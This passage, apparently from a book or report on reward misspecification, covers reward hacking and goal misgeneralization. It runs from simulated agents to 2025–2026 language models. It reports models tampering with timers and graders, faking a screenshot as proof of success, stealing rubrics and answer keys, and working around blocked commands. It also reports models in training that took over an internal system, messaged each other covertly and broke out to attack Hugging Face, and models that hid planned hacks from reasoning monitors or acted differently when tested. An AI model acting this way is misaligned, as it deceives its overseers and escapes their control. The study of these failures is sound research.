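*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested how often a flawed reward does harm and whether more capable agents do more harm. The researchers defined a true reward for each of four simulated tasks, trained agents on proxies for it (nine in total), and scored them by the true reward. The agents controlled some of the cars on a highway, set the level of social distancing during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers repeated this with neural networks of different sizes. Depending on the task, the largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

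| Task | What the designer wants | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks do worse? | Sudden drop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Too small a penalty for accelerating | No | No |
| Traffic | The same | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | The same | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | The same | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
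| COVID | Low health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | The same | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Too little weight on smoothness | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | A reward for surviving without shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Low cost to the patient | Medical risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the network switched to a different kind of behaviour past a certain size, and its proxy reward jumped while its true reward fell abruptly.

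Such a point occurs in the third traffic case, where simulated human drivers fill the main road and the network controls cars that join from a ramp. Smaller networks merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stop their cars on the ramp and never merge, so nobody on the main road has to brake.

An invented example shows why this earns more reward. Ten cars are on the main road and one is on the ramp, each car has a kilometre to drive, and the simulation lasts ten minutes.

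| | Speed of the ten cars | Speed of the ramp car | Average speed | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ramp car merges | 20 m/s | 15 m/s | 19.5 m/s | 52 s |
| The ramp car stays put | 25 m/s | 0 m/s | 22.7 m/s | 91 s |

Average speed rises by a sixth, but the average trip takes almost twice as long. A stopped car can lower the average speed only slightly, because it is one car among many, but its own trip gets longer for as long as it waits. Stopping is about the easiest thing a car can do, so the larger networks' advantage was presumably that they learned stopping increased the reward.

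Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways, each in a different task. In Riverraid, they trained the agent for longer, and its true reward first rose along with the proxy and then fell. In the highway task, they let the network choose its acceleration more precisely instead of rounding it to coarse steps. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. In the COVID task, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the simulated population, but the true reward fell slightly.

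The Riverraid run used the proxy that gives too little weight to smoothness. That proxy had done no harm when only the size of the network changed, so a flaw that looks harmless along one dimension of capability may still do damage along another.

More capability clearly helped in the other Riverraid case. Larger networks shot less, as the proxy encouraged, but they also steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which earn points in the real game. Scoring well on the flawed proxy still took much the same flying skill as playing the real game well. A few agents avoided needing that skill by exploiting a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or going anywhere.

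Two of the five harmful cases are debatable. In the COVID task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as worse because Pan and colleagues assume that the public will resent strict rules when few people are visibly ill. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, an avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved, but many patients would choose that treatment anyway. The three traffic cases are the clear examples of harm, and all of them come from one simulator.

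### Why a good proxy can still fail

Such failures can occur even when the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs of a policy and found that it was positive in most of the cases they examined, including some where larger networks did harm. The one clear exception was the highway proxy that replaced commute time with speed. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for agents at the very beginning of training, because training moves a policy toward situations where the two rewards diverge.

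*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. It proves that if an agent may choose any policy, including partly random ones, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one is constant. An agent can't learn anything from a constant reward, so every useful but imperfect proxy allows some change of policy that improves the score and makes the result worse. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find that change, and in four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, larger networks did not.

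Policies that exploit a flawed reward can also be hard to detect. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors, each using a different measure of how far a suspect policy's behavior differed from that of a smaller policy people had already approved. Random guessing would rank a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 50% of the time. The best result was 88.9%, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five sets of policies.

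### Language models that game their tests

A language model working as an agent usually also has a score to reach, such as tests its program must pass or a running time it must beat. It can exploit flaws in that score after training has ended, and researchers also call this reward hacking.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of all attempts, but the rate varied by task. In one task from METR's benchmark RE-Bench, o3 had to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster. It successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time. With so few runs, the true rate on that task could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 40%. The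 most hackable RE-Bench task was a different one, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*.

METR scored successful hacks as 0. In its capability results, a run in which o3 rewrote the clock therefore looks the same as one in which it made no progress, although only the second is a capability failure.

The 2026 rates in the table below range from 0% to about 80%. The highest comes from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from MIRI, whose researchers have long predicted this kind of failure. It concerns an early version of the MirrorCode programming tasks, on which METR saw Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try various elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists results from the company's own tests, which include coding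 problems and on-screen tasks that nobody can solve honestly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares how often two models went beyond the target they had permission to work on when given hard or impossible tasks. The last two rows come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post about a benchmark of environments that tempt a model to cheat.

| Test | Model | Rate | Rate when told not to |
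|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode, early version | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 80% | – |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Impossible on-screen tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 31.6% |
| Impossible on-screen tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Exceeding the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards | 48% | – |
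| Exceeding the authorised target | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | – |
| Tempting environments | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 30% | – |
| Tempting environments | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 10% | – |

Cheating rates are comparable only within the same test. On an impossible problem, the model can only cheat or fail, so cheating rates are much higher than in ordinary work. In each of the last three tests, the newer model cheated less. Telling a model not to cheat usually reduced cheating, but Opus 4.6 cheated more on the on-screen tasks when told not to.

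*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks in early 2026 involved cheating, even though the tasks could be completed honestly. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the task was complete. Another accidentally saw the right answer, then widened its margin of error so that its result would not look suspiciously precise.

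### Getting around an obstacle

Current language models can often get around an obstacle, whereas Knight Capital's router and MCAS could not get around a loss of power. Rogero reports that when developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that stores code and sometimes the answers to coding tests, the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

In a test of web research, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the encoded answer key. Anthropic documented two runs in which it recovered the answers and sixteen in which it tried and failed. Cheating also takes skill, so a less able model that tried it would mostly have failed.

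In the most serious case, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal system for managing software for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain control of the system. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued the training. Days later the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Shortly afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

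That incident passes all the tests for redirection. The models used a wide range of skills, they kept working toward a high score when one method was blocked, and weaker models would have done less damage. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found a similar consistency in an experiment that Rogero describes. They fine-tuned o3 to hold particular beliefs about what its users, its developers and its grader each preferred, then looked at cases where these preferences conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and did so more as its training went on.

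### Do abler language models exploit their scores more?

Pan and colleagues' results with larger networks suggest that more capable language models should exploit their scores more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this. It uses eight situations where a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota on the last day of the quarter only by recording invalid sales. In another, a model has to summarise several texts, one of which is missing, and has access to the checking program, which tests only whether the answer is in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program and invented a summary.

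Every leading model tested gamed the score at least sometimes in most of the eight situations. xAI's Grok 4 did it most, and the two Claude models did it least.

They also compared four pairs of open models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In all four pairs, the trained version gamed the score more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks, which resemble the material these models trained on, and 43% on the rest. Some of the untrained versions could not game the more complicated tasks because they never got far enough to try. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect that varied by model, with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recording more invalid sales and the Claude models recording fewer.

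Comparisons between different models give less consistent results. Of the studies Rogero surveys, one by the software company Cursor found that more capable models did more reward hacking, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same trend, but with Claude models as the exception, and *SpecBench* found less reward hacking in more capable models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, so often that METR did not treat the results as a reliable measure of its abilities. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, is more capable and stayed within its target in every run of OpenAI's test.

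These findings are easier to reconcile if greater ability can both increase and reduce cheating. A more capable model finds more loopholes, but it also solves more tasks honestly and so has less to gain from exploiting a loophole, as in the bluffing experiments. More capable models would then cheat less on tasks they can solve and more on tasks they can't, which fits the high rates of cheating on impossible problems. Developers can also train against cheating, and their effort varies by model. Many have a strong reason to do so, because Anthropic found that models that learn to hack their rewards also begin to misbehave in unrelated ways.

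Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can often catch them planning a hack there. But if developers penalise in training what the monitor catches, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and still carry out the hack. Google reported in October 2026 that it had mistakenly applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning, and that the model afterwards took more of its shortcuts without mentioning them.

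### When a learned reward is pursued too far

In CoastRunners and on the simulated highway, people wrote the reward formula by hand. A reward model learned from human judgements, like the one used to train GPT-2, has errors that nobody wrote into it, and a policy can find them by trial and error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a language model exploits a flawed reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model to score well on one of these. As optimisation continued, the small model's scores for the language model's output kept rising, while the large model's scores rose, levelled off and then fell.

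Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original, so that d grows as the model moves away from its old way of writing. In the simplest version, the language model writes many answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The score from the large reward model then follows

R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

where α reflects how fast the text improves at first and β how fast the small model's errors catch up. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole improvement has gone. With reinforcement learning the formula is d · (α − β · log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. A KL penalty, which discourages a large d, can keep the model from going too far past the peak.

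The curves don't show what happens to the text. It can turn into meaningless repetition, as it did when GPT-2 wrote "easily easily easily" for a program that rated reviews. But agents can keep their skills while they exploit a learned reward. Pan and colleagues mention an agent that learned to hit the ball back and forth forever in the video game Pong instead of winning the point.

The difference seems to be whether a high reward still takes skill. A player who keeps a rally going has to predict the ball's path as well as one who wants to win. A string of repeated adverbs takes no skill, so once the program gave it a nearly perfect score, nothing in the reward kept the model's writing grammatical. The same applies to games and simulations, where the boat had to return to the lagoon's targets at the right moment but the plane that exploited the Riverraid bug did not have to fly.

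Recent cases from large developers are milder, perhaps because developers would not release a model that writes nonsense. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Its standard tests and a trial with some users had gone well, although a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The model still wrote fluently and could still solve problems, so the error redirected its capability rather than destroying it.

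In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. Rogero recounts that OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and that it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their answers to train further models, which spread the habit. The rest of an answer could still be perfectly good, so a flaw like this in a reward model can redirect a very small part of what a model does without affecting the rest.

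### Striking cases and silent failures

*Your AIs don't do what you want* (2026) is a collection of more than 3,000 examples of reward hacking. Such a collection, however large, can't show what a flawed reward usually does, because nobody collects the training runs that a flawed reward simply ruined. People write blog posts about a burning boat that outscores human players in a video game, but an engineer whose simulated robot just lies on its back will correct the reward and start again without reporting it.

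Researchers can remove part of this bias by choosing the flaw before they see what it does. Pan and colleagues reported both the five cases in which larger networks did harm and the four in which they did not. Egashira and colleagues also chose their grader's errors in advance, and most of their results would never have appeared in a collection of striking hacks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran every model through the same situations and counted the honest runs too, which makes their comparison of models before and after training much more reliable than comparing anecdotes.

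Researchers who study reward hacking choose situations where it is possible, so their rates apply only when there is an opportunity. If 5% of a model's tasks have a score that it can exploit, and it exploits 20% of those, it will cheat on 1% of all tasks. These invented figures resemble METR's results for o3, but nobody knows how common opportunities are in ordinary use. Results from one kind of opportunity also don't carry over well to another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted flaws and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, even when the flaws were of the same type.

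Records of real work avoid the problem of artificial situations. Transluce, a research organisation, searched transcripts of people working with coding agents for cases where the agent exaggerated its success or weakened the checks on its work. Rogero reports that both were common and that nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a severe case. But these agents had already passed their developers' tests, so the transcripts would not include models that a bad reward had wrecked.

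Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly tell tests from real use. This may also lower measured rates of cheating. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the instructions said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, and adds that Fable 5.2 did cheat on a public programming task whose flaws were accidental.

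In Anthropic's audit of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Even if a model never cheats in n independent runs, its true cheating rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 3% after 100 clean runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

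Companies also decide much of what outsiders learn. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could remove non-public details about themselves. METR marked such removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. The report also doesn't cover training runs that developers abandoned because the model had stopped making sense. Without a count of those runs, nobody can say whether a flawed reward more often produces a model that exploits it skillfully or one that is useless.

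## Game-playing agents that kept their skill and pursued the wrong goal

An agent that hacks its reward gets a high score for doing something its makers did not want. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the agent competently pursues a different goal and so gets little reward once conditions change. The design error is in the training conditions, which included too few situations where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy required different actions.

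Langosco and colleagues published the first experiments to show agents keeping their skill while pursuing the wrong goal. They trained agents on arcade games adapted from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and learned from 100,000 levels.

### A coin at the end of every level

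In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Moving right had earned the full reward in training and was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin.

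The researchers recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it reached the end but missed the coin. They measured capability failures on levels like those in training, and goal misgeneralization on levels with a moved coin. The first count therefore shows how well the agents played under familiar conditions, but comparing the two counts doesn't show which failure a moved coin causes more often.

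Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. Their agent, trained with the coin always at the end, earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was collecting coins only by bumping into them. When they let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

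### Corners, colours and keys

In the first of two maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. Other agents, trained with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner, also headed for the corner instead of the cheese unless the region was quite large, presumably because going to the corner during training still brought them close to the cheese.

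In the other maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The researchers then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding runs in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner. Choosing the gem is an error only if the makers wanted the agent to seek lines, because its training was equally consistent with seeking yellow things.

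The preference for colour came partly from how screens encode colour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and its training levels.

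An agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some agents went for the gem because they had learned to find the yellow line mainly through the red channel, where a green line does not show up. Others relied on the green channel and tended to prefer the green line.

Some agents in these experiments also lost skill. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. Most agents kept this skill when the new line was red or green, but some lost part of it when the line was blue. In another experiment, with 512 agents trained to find a white line, one did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. The same training procedure can therefore produce a capable agent with the wrong goal or a less capable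 agent, depending on the seed and on what the agent encounters after training.

Langosco and colleagues' third game rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test reversed that ratio, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen. That behavior is partly a capability failure, since no route through the maze leads to those keys.

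In a final CoinRun experiment, the researchers found two different proxies inside one agent. The learning algorithm trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, and it peaked when the agent stood just in front of the final wall. An actor with the same proxy would have stayed there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and continued right all 114 times it got that far, so inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

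### Testing for an agent or a device

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires a low reward in the new environment and behaviour that looks more like an agent pursuing some reward than like a device following fixed rules. They tried out this comparison on four kinds of path across a grid:

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
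| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders from an unfamiliar starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.067 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means the explanation makes the path more probable. For the path to the old position, the difference is 15.9, so that path is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable for an agent as for a device. The wandering path is about 14 times as probable for a device as for an agent. The test thus distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability failure, although both paths miss the goal.

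The researchers wrote these paths themselves instead of taking them from trained agents. The purposeful paths took the shortest route. The wanderer took up to 50 random steps, but followed the familiar route if it came across it. The table shows that the definition works on clear-cut cases, but it doesn't show how trained agents behave. In larger environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and it is hard to decide beforehand how much weight to give each possible goal. For the arcade games, the researchers instead watched the agents and proposed a plausible goal.

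### A stricter definition

Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Suppose a mouse goes to the corner because it can't recognise cheese anywhere else and would have to learn to do so from scratch. It would satisfy Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Their definition also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning.

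Their main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. It receives a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then supplied an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, steering skilfully around obstacles as it accumulated penalties. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the mistake.

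They also flipped the same agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. The agent could therefore lose its capability or pursue the wrong goal, depending on how its situation changed. Pursuing the wrong goal was worse, because following the anti-expert led to a heavily negative score, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually score 0 or 1.

In another example, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. It can pick up shields, which protect it from monsters but earn no reward. Shah and colleagues trained it in games of 25 steps, in which monsters are nearly always around, and tested it in games of 200 steps. In the longer games it often destroyed all the monsters, but afterward it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

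The agent shifted somewhat toward apples, but less than an agent trained on the full 200 steps. An agent trained on 100 steps, which had experienced a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended.

### When a proxy can survive training

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization:

- The training must be varied enough to build robust skills. Otherwise the agent tends to memorise simple sequences of actions, which fail when anything changes.
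- There must be a proxy that goes along with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it later.

The first condition, varied training, makes redirection depend partly on how well the agent is trained. Designers who vary the obstacles but always put the coin in the same place remove the causes of capability failure but leave a proxy for the goal, the coin's usual location. Both conditions are easy to meet, because most real tasks need varied training and complex environments contain many proxies, such as the food and love that humans pursue instead of maximising their descendants. But meeting them does not guarantee redirection, because an agent may still learn the intended goal.

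How rare do the telling situations have to be? Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal answer. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can cost the agent reward, and let ε be how far below the best possible average reward training may stop. Rewards run from 0 to 1. They prove that if

α ≤ ε

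then some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly is good enough to pass.

For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of the average reward. If training stops within 0.02 of the best average, it may produce this mouse. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, an agent that ignored the coin in the 2% of levels where it had moved would have lost at most 2% of the reward, and that loss was evidently enough for training to correct most of the error.

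One proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the reward a policy gets on a level and the reward the best policy would get there. A program searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. If the mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, so the program keeps producing such mazes until the mouse changes its behaviour. In theory, a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will also get an average reward within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. In practice, existing methods of this kind were less prone to goal misgeneralization than ordinary training, but they sometimes failed to prevent it.

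The developers don't need to know the proxy in advance, but they do need to be able to create the unusual levels and reward the agent correctly in them. This is easy in a maze but harder when a person or another model has to judge the results. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict what the evaluator will say rather than to be honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. The two goals lead to different answers only when the evaluator is wrong, which never happens in such training.

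### How orderly the learned preferences are

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested many more combinations of training and test conditions. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and 96 learned two in sequence. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

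To test whether the agents' choices were consistent, the researchers gave each object a score like a chess player's rating. If the choices were consistent, the higher-rated object would usually win, and an agent that preferred crosses to rings and rings to diamonds would also prefer crosses to diamonds. Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs with 89.73% accuracy. Training did not require this consistency, because each stage rewarded the agent for reaching only one kind of object.

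According to the appendix, this figure covers 297 agents, including many trained with a second, unrewarded object present, and excludes near-ties. It is also a poor guide to whether the agents reached either object. An agent that reached one object in 6 episodes out of 100, the other in 2 and neither in 92 would still be scored as clearly preferring the first.

Brown and Young recorded how often episodes ended after 200 steps with neither object reached, but give no overall rate. They mention that agents typically don't pursue most objects. Their model of how preferences form allows a rough estimate of that rate. It gives each colour and shape a value, adds the two to score an object, and sets the score for reaching nothing at 0. The probability of each outcome is proportional to e raised to its score. Training raises the score of the trained object, mostly through the features the network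 learns most readily.

With the published parameters, the model gives these probabilities for an agent trained only to find a red cross:

| Objects in the maze | Reaches the first | Reaches the second | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross alone | 81% | – | 19% |
| Blue cross and red diamond | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Blue diamond and black ring | 13% | 10% | 77% |

These are calculations from the model, not observed rates, and its predictions are off by about 20 percentage points on average. But they suggest that agents often reached neither object when neither resembled their goal. The agents had not learned to prefer idleness, since training penalized them 0.1 for each step without reaching the goal, so these episodes look more like capability failure. If the estimate is roughly right, agents are redirected when something in their surroundings resembles their goal, and tend to stop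 acting effectively when nothing does.

In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of Langosco and colleagues' result. An agent trained to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, so a wrong goal can come from an earlier stage of training even if the latest stage rewarded something else.

### Lost scores, intact ability

Language models can generalise wrongly in similar ways. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown quantities. Every example showed a computer asking for the missing values and then giving the answer. When the researchers asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" before the right answer. It could do the sum, but it behaved as though it had to ask a question first.

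A model can also fail completely at a task it is still able to do. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, using Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. They gave it easy multiple-choice science questions, each with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front. The same questions appeared under both labels.

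They first trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the opposite. Each answer began with the character's name. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only. They rewarded correct answers and paid no attention to the name. Alice earned rewards and Bob did not, so the model came to answer as Alice every time:

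| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under label A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy under label B | 0.40 | 0 |

Before this training, the Gemma model scored 65.1% on these questions, so reinforcement learning had taught it little about science. The training had mainly changed which character answered, and the model picked up Alice's habit of refusing under label B along with her correct answers under label A. When the team trained on label B instead, the model answered as Bob, and its accuracy under label A collapsed.

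Changing one letter in the prompt shows that training hadn't destroyed the model's ability, though someone who tested it only under label B would conclude that it had. The score of zero also suggests that the ability remained, because guessing among four options would get about a quarter of the answers right. In one variation, the team had the model give the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. A model has to identify the correct answer to do this reliably.

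The collapse to zero also occurred in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in a version that used two different sets of questions instead of labels. In another version, the labels were years, and each character answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 or 2026 restored the answers for that year, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero throughout. If developers kept updating such a model on recent tasks, it would still fail on the next year's tasks.

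Barzdukas and colleagues call their constructions deliberately simple and artificial. They planted both characters themselves, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training creates anything similar.

### From demonstrations to real systems

Most of the other evidence can't show how often goal misgeneralization happens either. Langosco and colleagues designed their experiments to produce it, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they did the same for many of their examples. The agent that followed the anti-expert is an exception because another team trained it for a different purpose, but Shah and colleagues chose the test that exposed the misgeneralization.

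Shah and colleagues suggest getting closer to a base rate by listing the features that stay fixed during training, varying each one in a test, and counting how many of the changes lead to competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Brown and Young come closest to this by testing every pair of objects instead of a few striking ones. But they varied only colour and shape, and their main results don't distinguish agents that skilfully chose the wrong object from agents that seldom reached any object.

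Hadshar found no examples of goal misgeneralization in deployed systems in 2023, and considers some of the differences between training and test in the published demonstrations very crude. Hadshar also objects that researchers observe only behaviour, so an agent that seems to have learned a wrong goal may just be following a bad rule of thumb. This objection matters less for the question of what design errors do, because the CoinRun agent reached the wrong place competently whether or not it had anything like a goal. It would matter for predicting what the agent does next, as the permeable wall showed.

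In larger systems it can also be unclear whether the reward was correct. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to shoplift. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained few harmful requests, so it learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have rewarded such answers. If so, the model learned what it was rewarded for, and the fault was a specification error.

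Hadshar's strongest objection is that in real settings, systems that learn a wrong goal often lose capability too, as with the classifier that treated rulers as a sign of cancer. Shah and colleagues describe a similar system for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, which partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken the image. Neither system is much use to a doctor once the ruler or the hospital no longer predicts disease.

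The objection is convincing for classifiers, because a classifier only outputs a label. If it detects the wrong thing, the label is wrong and little other useful behaviour remains. Langosco and colleagues chose games partly because an agent's knowledge of how its world works is easier to separate from its goal. Jumping over a pit takes the same skill whether the agent is heading for a coin or a wall. A wrong goal is therefore more likely to leave competence intact in systems with many skills that serve many goals, such as robots and AI agents that use computers, than in systems that do a single task.

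## Models trained on flawed examples

Language models also have many skills that can serve many goals. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had trained to write unsafe code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, although one would expect training on bad examples of a single skill to worsen only that skill.

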